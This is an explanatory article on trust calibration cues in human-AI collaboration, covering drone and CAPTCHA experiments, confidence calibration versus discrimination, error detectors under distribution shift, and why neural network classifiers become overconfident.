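# When trust calibration cues depend on an AI system's ability to predict its own errors

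## What does a trust calibration cue need to know about the AI?

A trust calibration cue is a signal in an AI system's interface that prompts the user to rely on the system more or less. It can be a line of text, a sound, a warning sign or a number on a gauge. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have long studied how pilots, plant operators and drivers decide when to leave a job to automation and when to take over. A cue is useful only if it appears at the right moment, which depends on how well the AI is performing, so a person or a system has to supply that information.

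*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, and it doesn't always match their trust. For example, an operator may trust the automation but work by hand because there is no time to engage it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. The most relevant part of trustworthiness here is reliability, the probability that the AI does a given task correctly under the present conditions. Trust calibration is the process of adjusting a user's trust to match the AI's reliability.

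Trust calibration often goes wrong in practice. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. This is over-trust, relying on automation where the user would do better alone. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, an example of under-trust, or refusing to rely on automation where it would do better. Researchers usually infer both from behaviour. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Many findings about "trust" are therefore strictly findings about reliance.

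### Three quantities and a rule

The term "trust calibration cue" in its present sense belongs to Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, two researchers in Japan. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, considered a user who faces a run of similar tasks and decides each time whether to hand the task to an AI agent. They described the situation with three probabilities:

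- P_auto, the agent's reliability: the chance that the agent succeeds at the task;
- P_trust, the user's estimate of P_auto, which stands for the user's trust;
- P_man, the user's capability: the chance that the user succeeds working by hand.

On the simplest definition a user over-trusts whenever P_trust exceeds P_auto. Nobody can read P_trust directly, however, and a user can overrate an agent without making a bad choice. Someone who succeeds 70% of the time and believes that an 85% reliable agent is 95% reliable is mistaken, but is right to use it. Okamura and Yamada therefore changed the definition to one about choices. A user over-trusts when they believe the agent is better at the task than they are and in fact it is worse:

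P_trust > (the user's own estimate of P_man), and P_man > P_auto.

In under-trust, the user believes the agent is less likely to succeed than they are, when it is actually more likely to. The user's choice reveals what they believe, since a user who hands over the task presumably thinks the agent is more likely to succeed. To tell whether that belief is correct, the designer has to know whether the agent is more or less reliable than the user on this task and in these conditions, which can't be learned from watching the user.

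At each task, the software flags the user's choice if they chose the agent while P_man was greater than P_auto. It shows a cue if the current choice and at least one of the previous two are flagged, so a single doubtful choice does not trigger a cue.

### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada tested the rule with a simulated drone that flew along a road looking for potholes. At each checkpoint the participant clicked "Auto" to accept the drone's automatic inspection or "Manual" to look at the road image and decide for themselves. Manual inspection took longer, and participants had 8.5 minutes to complete 22 checkpoints. The instructions gave 75% as the average success rate of manual inspection. For the first six checkpoints after training, the weather was fine and the drone's reliability was 90%. Then a thunderstorm began and reliability dropped to 50%. A gauge on the screen showed every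 participant the drone's reliability throughout.

Okamura and Yamada randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group received no cues. The other four each received a different cue whenever the rule detected over-trust: a red warning sign, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or a speech bubble reading "This choice might not be a good idea." Of 194 participants, 78 steered the drone away from the route and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis, in groups of 18 to 29. Losing so many participants calls for some caution about small differences between groups.

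| Group | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, bad weather | Sensitivity d′, bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Warning sign | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Speech bubble | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Animated drone | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

People without cues increased their share of manual inspections only from 0.15 to 0.22 in the storm, a difference that chance could explain, although the gauge in front of them had dropped. With the speech bubble, the share rose from 0.17 to 0.63. All four cue groups shifted significantly towards manual inspection, but in the storm only the speech-bubble group inspected manually significantly more often than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the text worked best because it referred to the choice the user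 had just made, whereas the sign and the tone were general alarms.

The performance results are less clear. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an inspector tells potholes from sound road, regardless of how inclined they are to report one, and a value of zero means guessing. Sensitivity fell in every group when the storm came. It fell least with the speech bubble, to 0.92, which was significantly higher than the 0.38 without cues. Accuracy, the share of correct inspections, did not differ significantly among the five groups.

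Still, the accuracy figures are close to what the change in behaviour should produce. In the storm, participants who inspected by hand were right 86% of the time, and the drone was right 50% of the time. A group that does 63% of the work by hand should therefore be right about 73% of the time, and one that does 22% by hand about 58%. The measured values were 72% and 60%. The cue probably did improve accuracy, but the groups were too small, and inspected too few checkpoints in the storm, to establish this.

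A second experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), also tested under-trust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight, with the weather changing between blocks. The drone's reliability was 88% in good weather and 50% in bad. Among those who began in good weather and received the speech bubble, the share of manual inspections rose from 0.19 to 0.50 in the storm and fell to 0.22 when it cleared. Without cues, it stayed between 0.23 and 0.28. Among those who began in the storm, the cue group used the drone more when the weather cleared, while the group without cues did not change significantly. When the storm returned, the group without cues did switch back to manual inspection, which Okamura and Yamada take as a sign that 16 tasks were enough for them to learn the drone's limits unaided. Cues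 may therefore mainly help people learn those limits sooner.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, Okamura (2020) adds a third experiment in which people continuously steered a semi-autonomous drone, and reports that the method worked there too.

These results show that a well-timed cue can influence people when an accurate gauge does not. But the experimenters knew P_auto because they had set it, an advantage no deployed system has. The script specified both the storm and the drone's failure in it, so the software did not have to detect the failure. Okamura and Yamada call a model for estimating which of P_man and P_auto is larger "beyond the scope of this paper", and suggest that designers could calculate reliability from the sensor models and algorithms inside the agent. P_man looks easier to estimate, since trial runs can measure it. Before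 the second experiment, 32 other people inspected the images by hand and succeeded 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad. The gap between people and the drone was small in good weather (83% against 88%) and large in the storm. If an estimate of the drone's reliability fell on the wrong side of the user's own success rate, the cue would give the wrong advice.

### Two attempts to fill the gap

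Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system called the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which takes its estimate of reliability from the AI. Workers read CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. For each image, they chose whether to type the five characters themselves or let an image-recognition network do it. The cue was the network's confidence in its reading.

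For each image, the system estimates the network's chance of success from its confidence, using a logistic regression (a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) trained on cases where the right answer was known. A second model uses the worker's history with the AI to predict the chance that they will hand over the image, both with and without the cue. The system then shows the cue or leaves it out, whichever brings the worker's predicted reliance closer to the network's chance of success. In one logged case, the network's chance of success was 85.4%, and the model predicted 65.7% reliance with the cue and 34.9% without it. The cue was predicted to narrow the gap from about 50 points to about 20, so the system showed it, and the worker rightly chose the AI.

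In a test with 52 workers, choices stayed about equally good as the system showed fewer cues. Workers in an earlier data collection, who received cues at random, made worse choices as cues became rarer. Comparing the test with this earlier group gives weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would.

The Predictive Reliance Calibrator has no term for P_man, the probability that the worker would be right without the network. Fukuchi and Yamada call this an important limitation. Workers who typed the characters themselves were right 84.4% of the time, so when the network has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly, the sensible advice is to type it. The system instead steers the worker towards relying on the network about 60% of the time.

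*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) is a testbed that applies the same idea to a chatbot. In the study, 15 people carried out hiring, financial or legal tasks with a commercial language model while the software kept two running scores between 0 and 1. The human score combines the participant's ratings of each answer with whether they accepted it. The machine score is meant to represent how trustworthy the system is. If the human score is higher than the machine score by more than a set margin (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the software records over-trust and displays a warning. If the human score is lower by more than the margin, the software records under-trust and displays the message "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency."

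The machine score starts at 0.925, the model's result on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and changes only when a researcher watching the session records an event and grades its severity. Neither source is the model's performance on the task at hand. In one legal session, the score fell from 0.925 to 0.730 and then to 0.492 as the researcher recorded two faults that the team had planted, and returned to 0.730 after a correction. If the model made an unplanned mistake that the participant noticed but the researcher did not record, the score stayed the same, and the log recorded the participant's justified loss of confidence as miscalibration.

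Participants' initial human scores, which came from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 sessions began in under-trust, before anyone had typed a question. Ding and colleagues call this a design flaw and propose that the next version start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or leave the state undefined until there is enough evidence. CRiDiT also has no term for the user's own success rate, so even a perfect machine score could not show whether a participant would have done better alone.

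### Where an estimate can come from

Of the systems described so far, only the Predictive Reliance Calibrator gets its figure from the AI. Such a figure is called a self-estimate, which is the AI's own estimate of its reliability on a task, whatever method produces it. Designers use self-estimates because in ordinary use the right answer isn't available to check the AI against. There are three main kinds of self-estimate, and the CAPTCHA task can illustrate all of them.

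A confidence score is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that its answer is right. The CAPTCHA network assigns a probability to every possible character in each of five positions. Fukuchi and Yamada calculated its confidence score by multiplying the highest probability from each position, up to a scaling factor. If each of those probabilities is 0.9, the product is about 0.59.

Failure prediction estimates, before the outcome is known, whether a particular output or attempt is wrong. It can use the confidence score, as the logistic regression did, along with anything else that was associated with past failures. A separate model can make the prediction.

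Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike those the model was trained on, without considering the model's answer. Fukuchi and Yamada kept two of their four sets of CAPTCHA images out of the network's training, and such a detector would aim to flag images from those two sets. The link to reliability is indirect, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. Some of the workers seem to have made a similar judgement by eye. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 mentioned using visual features such as a blue background to decide who should do an image.

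### Calibration and discrimination

A self-estimate can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as a single number, the expected calibration error. (In "trust calibration", the word means a match between a person's trust and a system's reliability; here "calibration" alone refers to the scores.)

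Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

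An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. This matters if a cue has to identify which tasks the user should take over. For example, a user working alone might have a 75% chance of getting any given task right. Because that is below the AI's reported confidence, no cue would ever appear, and the pair would get 80 of 100 tasks right. If the AI instead reported 100% confidence in each right answer and 0% in each wrong one, the user would take over exactly the 20 tasks the AI gets wrong, get 15 of them right, and raise the total to 95.

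Scores that discriminate well can still produce bad cues if they are poorly calibrated. Suppose the AI attaches 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but both scores are below the user's 75%, so a system that took them at face value would give a cue on every task. A user who followed the cues would do every task by hand and get 75 right, fewer than with the AI that always attached 80%. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 would bring the total back to 95, but finding it takes a record of which answers turned out to be right. Okamura and Yamada's rule compares two probabilities, so it needs calibrated scores. The scores must also discriminate well to pick out the individual tasks on which to step in.

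Lee and See made a similar distinction about human trust, between its calibration and its resolution. Resolution is poor when large changes in the automation's capability produce only small changes in a person's trust. A user who feels moderately confident in the drone in any weather has trust with poor resolution, even if that confidence matches the drone's average record.

The drone experiment shows the limits of knowing an AI's reliability exactly. Used as a score, the drone's reliability setting is 0.9 in good weather and 0.5 in the storm, both correct by construction. Over equal numbers of inspections in each, its AUROC is about 0.74, because all inspections in the same weather get the same score. In the storm, the automatic inspection would have been right for about half of the choices that triggered a cue. The cue was still good advice, since people working by hand were right 86% of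 the time. A cue that appeared only when the automatic inspection was wrong would need a score that distinguished between storm images.

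## What goes wrong when the AI misjudges its own reliability?

The experimenters gave the drone's software the correct reliability figure, but a deployed system has to estimate its own. The AI's calibrated confidence score is one of the most common choices for this estimate, according to *Who Should I Trust* (2023). Okamura and Yamada's detection rule does not check the estimate. Ding and colleagues likewise point out that their chatbot testbed only estimates the user's actual trust and the system's actual trustworthiness, and that the quality of those estimates limits what any cue can achieve.

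### An estimate on the wrong side of the user

When the AI's self-estimate, Q, replaces P_auto, the rule warns a user who hands over the task if P_man is greater than Q, and encourages a user who works by hand to use the AI if P_man is less than Q. Which advice would help still depends on P_auto. If the software has P_man right, the rule gives bad advice only when Q and P_auto fall on opposite sides of P_man. The effect then depends on whether the user was handing over the task or working by hand.

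| User's choice | Who is really better | Q on the correct side of P_man | Q on the wrong side of P_man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands task to AI | User | Correct cue: a warning | Silent failure |
| Hands task to AI | AI | No cue needed | False cue: a needless warning |
| Works by hand | User | No cue needed | Cue in the wrong direction |
| Works by hand | AI | Correct cue: encouragement | No cue, and the user does worse than the AI would |

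An AI that overestimates its reliability makes some errors without showing any cue (silent failures) and shows some cues that push the user's trust in the wrong direction. An AI that underestimates its reliability shows false cues, which waste the user's time and reduce accuracy, and it misses some cases where the user trusts it too little.

A large error in Q, the AI's estimate of its own reliability, does no harm if it leaves the advice unchanged. If the AI is 50% reliable, Q is 75% and the user succeeds 80% of the time, the advice is still to do the task manually, as it would be with the true figure. If the AI is instead 79% reliable and Q is 81%, a two-point error reverses the advice, but following it causes only one extra failure per hundred tasks on average. A user who follows wrong advice loses the difference between P_man and P_auto on each task. Whenever the advice is wrong, P_man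 lies between P_auto and Q, so the loss is always smaller than the error in Q, and only a large misjudgement can cause a large loss.

Suppose an AI is right 50% of the time but estimates its reliability at 90%, and users working by hand are right 80% of the time. A user who works by hand makes the better choice and gets 80 of 100 tasks right. The rule compares 80% with 90%, classifies the choice as under-trust and displays a cue to trust the AI more. If the user complies, they get 50 right. Another user who hands every task to the AI also gets 50 right but never sees a cue, because the rule uses the same comparison and classifies their over-trust as appropriate.

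Waiting for a second suspicious choice before showing a cue does not help, because an inflated self-estimate triggers the same wrong cue task after task. Okamura and Yamada also suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, to account for users who prefer to keep their hands free (γ below 1) or do the job themselves (γ above 1). A designer who doubted the self-estimate could raise γ, but in this example it would have to exceed 1.125 to stop the bad advice, since 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9. The software would then also advise people against relying on an AI that really was 89% reliable.

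Ding and colleagues' testbed may have wrongly encouraged participants to rely on the AI. When the machine score started from a benchmark result, 48 of the 144 logged steps counted as under-trust, the state that triggers a message encouraging reliance. Nobody measured how often participants would have been right alone, so it is unclear from the logs how many of those messages were wrong.

### A thousand tasks

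The rule above uses one self-estimate for a whole run of tasks, but many systems score each case separately. In selective prediction, the model answers alone when its score passes a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, and its accuracy on those cases.

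In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, an AI is right 90% of the time and a user is right 80% of the time. A detector flags 60% of the AI's errors and 10% of its correct answers, and the user redoes every flagged case by hand. Then conditions change, for example because a storm sets in. This is a distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it receives in use. The AI's accuracy drops to 50%, and the detector now flags only 20% of its errors. The user is still right 80% of the time.

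| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 100 | 500 |
| Errors flagged | 60 | 100 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Total cues | 150 | 150 |
| Correct among the 850 unflagged | 810 (95.3%) | 450 (52.9%) |
| Correct among the 150 redone by hand | 120 | 120 |
| Team total | 930 | 570 |

Before the shift, the team gets more tasks right than either the AI alone (900) or the user alone (800). After it, the team gets 230 fewer tasks right than the user would have alone.

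The user sees 150 cues per thousand tasks both before and after the shift, so nothing looks wrong. A user who tracked the flagged cases might even think the detector had improved, because the AI is wrong in 60 of the 150 before the shift and 100 after it. The problem is in the other 850 answers, which nobody redoes. Someone who checked 20 of them at random would expect to find one error before the shift and nine or ten after.

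The user doesn't notice that the AI has got worse because the detector has got worse too. If the detector had kept catching 60% of errors, the number of cues would have risen from 150 to 350, giving the user a reason to look closer. Even then, the team would have got 730 right, fewer than by hand.

Rabanser and Papernot measure selective classifiers against an ideal that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With this ranking and the same 150 cues, every case flagged after the shift would be a real error. But 350 errors would remain among the unflagged answers, 58.8% of which would be correct, and the team would get 620 cases right. A perfect ranking gives its full benefit only if the number of cues can grow with the number of errors. Flagging all 500 errors would raise the team's score to 900.

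In practice, the rate of cues would probably change. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, notes that keeping a model abstaining at the desired rate is difficult when the data change. A rise in cues would hint to the user that something had changed. A fall would be worse than the example, and Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found something close to that in models that classify satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for a small classifier, on images with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, the models' mean accuracy fell to 0.15, but their confidence stayed so high that they kept nearly all the cases. A person waiting for low-confidence cases would have received almost none, while about 85% of the answers were wrong.

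### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The totals of 930 and 570 assume that the user's errors are independent of the AI's, so that the user is right 80% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the user corrects fewer of the errors the detector finds.

Suppose the user is still right 80% of the time overall but succeeds with probability q on the AI's errors. Before the shift, their success rate on the AI's correct answers must be (0.8 − 0.1q)/0.9. Of the AI answers the user redoes, the 90 correct ones yield 80 − 10q correct results and the 60 errors yield 60q. Adding the 810 correct answers left alone gives the team a total of 890 + 50q. If the user's success is independent of the AI's, q is 0.8 and the total is 930. If q is 0.4, the total is 910. If q is 0.2, the total is 900, the same as the AI would get alone.

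The shifted case depends much less on this assumption. The same calculation gives 530 + 50q. Half the AI's answers are now wrong, so a user who is right 80% of the time overall must be right on at least 60% of the AI's errors (q ≥ 0.6). The team therefore gets between 560 and 580 answers right, however much the user's errors overlap with the AI's.

Human and AI errors overlap in practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgements on 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. Committees of three people working without AI help answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. They answered about 76% correctly when Anthropic's model Sonnet was right, but only 36.7% when it was wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41. The correlation between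 errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, so replacing the person with a second model would probably have increased the overlap.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar pattern in ten datasets of human decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When one unaided person and the AI disagreed, a second unaided person was right 71% of the time if the AI was right and 47% of the time if it was wrong. These figures would be about equal if errors were independent. Even so, their model, which assumes independence, correctly predicted which of two ways of combining human and AI judgements would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The assumption seems good enough for ranking ways of combining judgements, but too optimistic for predicting how much a team will gain.

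The user's errors may also overlap more with the AI's if the user sees the AI's suggestions before redoing a case. When Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, committee accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, down from 36.7%. They caution that this comparison between conditions does not establish that the assistance caused the drop.

### How the threshold and the base rate set the share of justified cues

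Signal detection theory was developed to describe how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who oversee AI systems. The theory fits an error detector just as well, with an AI error as the signal and a cue as the detector's response.

Suppose the detector gives each answer a suspicion score. The scores of wrong answers form one bell curve and those of correct answers another, lower on the scale, and the two overlap. The detector flags every answer above a threshold. The share of errors it flags is the hit rate, H, and the share of correct answers it flags is the false alarm rate, F. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′, which Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate as

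d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The detector in the example has a d′ of 1.53 before the shift and 0.44 after it. For curves of equal width, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.86 and 0.62.

Moving the threshold changes H and F together and leaves d′ alone. How many cues are justified also depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong:

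share of cues justified = H·b / (H·b + F·(1 − b)).

Wiczorek and Meyer tested an alarm with a d′ of 2.6 on a task where half the products were faulty, and it was right 90% of the time when it went off. The same alarm, at the same threshold, would be right half the time when it went off if 10% of products were faulty, and about 8% of the time if 1% were.

This creates a problem for accurate AI systems. If a user is right 80% of the time, independently of the AI, redoing flagged cases improves accuracy only if more than 20% of them are AI errors. In the example, 40% are. If the AI improved to 99% accuracy and the detector stayed the same, it would flag 6 errors and 99 correct answers, so only about 6% of the cues would be justified. A user who redid every flagged case would lower the team's number of correct answers from 990 to 975.

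*Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* describes a system that predicts which patients' symptoms will get worse after treatment. In a simulated deployment, with the threshold set so that about 10% of treatments triggered an alarm for nausea, 28.5% of the alarms were correct, compared with a base rate of 9.2%. The system caught 34.5% of the cases of worsening nausea. When each of nine symptoms had a 10% alarm rate, 35.7% of treatments triggered at least one alarm. Applying a single risk threshold of 41% to every symptom reduced the combined rate to 10%, but the system then gave no alarms for nausea or anxiety, the symptoms that worsened least often.

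The absence of a cue is also informative. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that, with a reliable alarm, the probability of a real problem is higher than the base rate after an alarm and lower without one. Before the shift, an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which rises to 40% with a cue and falls to 4.7% without one. After the shift, the chance is 50% overall and still 47% without a cue, so the user is taking reassurance from the absence of a cue when it provides almost no information.

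Designers who fear missed errors usually lower the threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces, which can teach operators to ignore the alarm. In the example, lowering the threshold has the following effects if the curves keep their shape:

| Correct answers flagged | Cues before shift | Justified before | Team total before | Cues after shift | Justified after | Team total after |
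|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 40% | 930 | 150 | 67% | 570 |
| 30% | 354 | 24% | 914 | 383 | 61% | 657 |
| 50% | 544 | 17% | 885 | 585 | 57% | 718 |
| 90% | 910 | 11% | 818 | 929 | 52% | 793 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 1,000 | 50% | 800 |

The original threshold was almost exactly the best one before the shift. Afterwards, lowering the threshold raises the total only because the user takes over more of the work. The total climbs towards 800, which is what the user would get with no AI and no detector, and no threshold beats that by even one task. With a d′ of zero, the detector would do no better than flagging cases at random, because the hit rate would equal the false alarm rate at every threshold and the share of justified cues would always equal the base rate.

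Rabanser and Papernot show that rescaling the scores while preserving their order also does little to bring a selective classifier closer to the ideal, because it rarely changes which cases rank lowest.

It is also hard to know in advance how many cues a threshold will produce. Ding and colleagues considered legal tasks the riskiest, so they set the narrowest margin there to make cues most frequent. But the gaps between the human and machine scores happened to be smaller in the legal sessions, so cues were due on only 64% of the legal steps, compared with 69% of the hiring steps and 82% of the financial ones.

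Shi and colleagues tested whether fitting thresholds to real confidence scores leads to better decisions. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, both between those of the two detectors in the example. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and pairing of people with models, they compared several ways of choosing between the human answer and the model's, including a threshold fitted on separate training questions. Even the best method for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the unaided committee had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

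## Are neural network classifiers overconfident, and why?

Many AI systems that advise people are neural network classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include networks that label scans as benign or malignant and the CAPTCHA reader in Fukuchi and Yamada's study. Since 2017, researchers have often described classifiers as overconfident, meaning that their confidence scores are higher than their success rate, which leads to silent failures. Later work shows that this is true of some models but not others.

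### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each category, called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher one means more support for that category. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

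The network's answer is the category with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence score. Suppose a network that chooses among cat, dog and fox produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The answer is "cat", with a confidence of 148.4/158.5, or 0.94.

Softmax outputs look like probabilities because they add up to 1, but nothing in the formula makes answers with a score of 0.94 right 94% of the time. Suppose a network gives "cat" a logit of 5 and two other classes logits of 2 and 1, so its confidence in "cat" is 0.94. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 0.997 and halving them lowers it to 0.74, but the answer is still "cat". Two networks can therefore give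 identical answers with very different confidence.

### Measuring the mismatch

To check a classifier's scores, researchers run it on test cases with known answers, sort its answers into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. A wide gap between confidence and accuracy may therefore involve only a few answers.

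The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The following example has 100 answers and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
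|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE. ECE also doesn't identify which gaps would lead users to worse decisions. A user who is right 85% of the time should take over the 50 cases in the top bin, where the network is right 80% of the time, but the network's average score of 0.95 there would keep a cue from appearing.

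The choice of bins also affects the result. Merging the first two bins lowers the ECE to 0.08 without changing any answers, because the underconfidence in one bin nearly cancels the overconfidence in the other. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE instead. With one answer per bin, the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0.32. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that changing the number of bins can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, so figures from the two papers are only roughly comparable.

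Test labels can also hide overconfidence. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that test sets usually give each case a single correct label, even where people disagree. If annotators split evenly over an image, a network that gives 0.95 to the official label counts as confident and right.

### The 2017 finding

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of newer, larger networks. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, and tested many other networks on images and text.

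| Test set | Network | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| 20 News (news articles, 20 topics) | Averaging network, 3 layers | 20.1% | 8.0% |
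| Street View House Numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.4% |

On CIFAR-100, LeNet was wrong nearly half the time, but its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet made far fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. The exceptions were the networks that classified house numbers and a set of Reuters articles, which made so few errors that there was little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy.

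The contrast between older and newer networks is much smaller on CIFAR-10, but even there the ResNet's ECE of 4.6% matters. If its scores were too high in every bin, its average confidence was about 98.4%, which implies 1.6 errors per hundred images. It actually made 6.2, so anyone using the scores to predict the number of errors would have underestimated it by a factor of nearly four.

### Why training inflates confidence

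Guo and colleagues then varied the design and training of their networks on CIFAR-100. Making a ResNet deeper or wider (with more filters in each layer) reduced its errors but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights (the numbers that training adjusts), improved calibration, and the ECE kept falling well past the point where accuracy was best. Developers had been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

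Their most concrete explanation is that training can reward higher confidence. A classifier learns by reducing its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct category. With logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for a third category, the loss is 0.07 if the photograph shows a cat and 3.07 if it shows a dog. Doubling the logits cuts the loss for a cat to 0.003 and raises the loss for a dog to 6.00. If every image had logits like these, doubling them would lower the total loss as long as there were at least 47 right answers for each wrong one.

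A large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, and can then keep reducing its training loss by making its logits larger. On new images, where it may be wrong a quarter of the time, larger logits increase the loss. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer ResNet. Its test error rate and log-loss both dropped at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when they cut the size of the training steps. The log-loss then rose while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more wrong answers.

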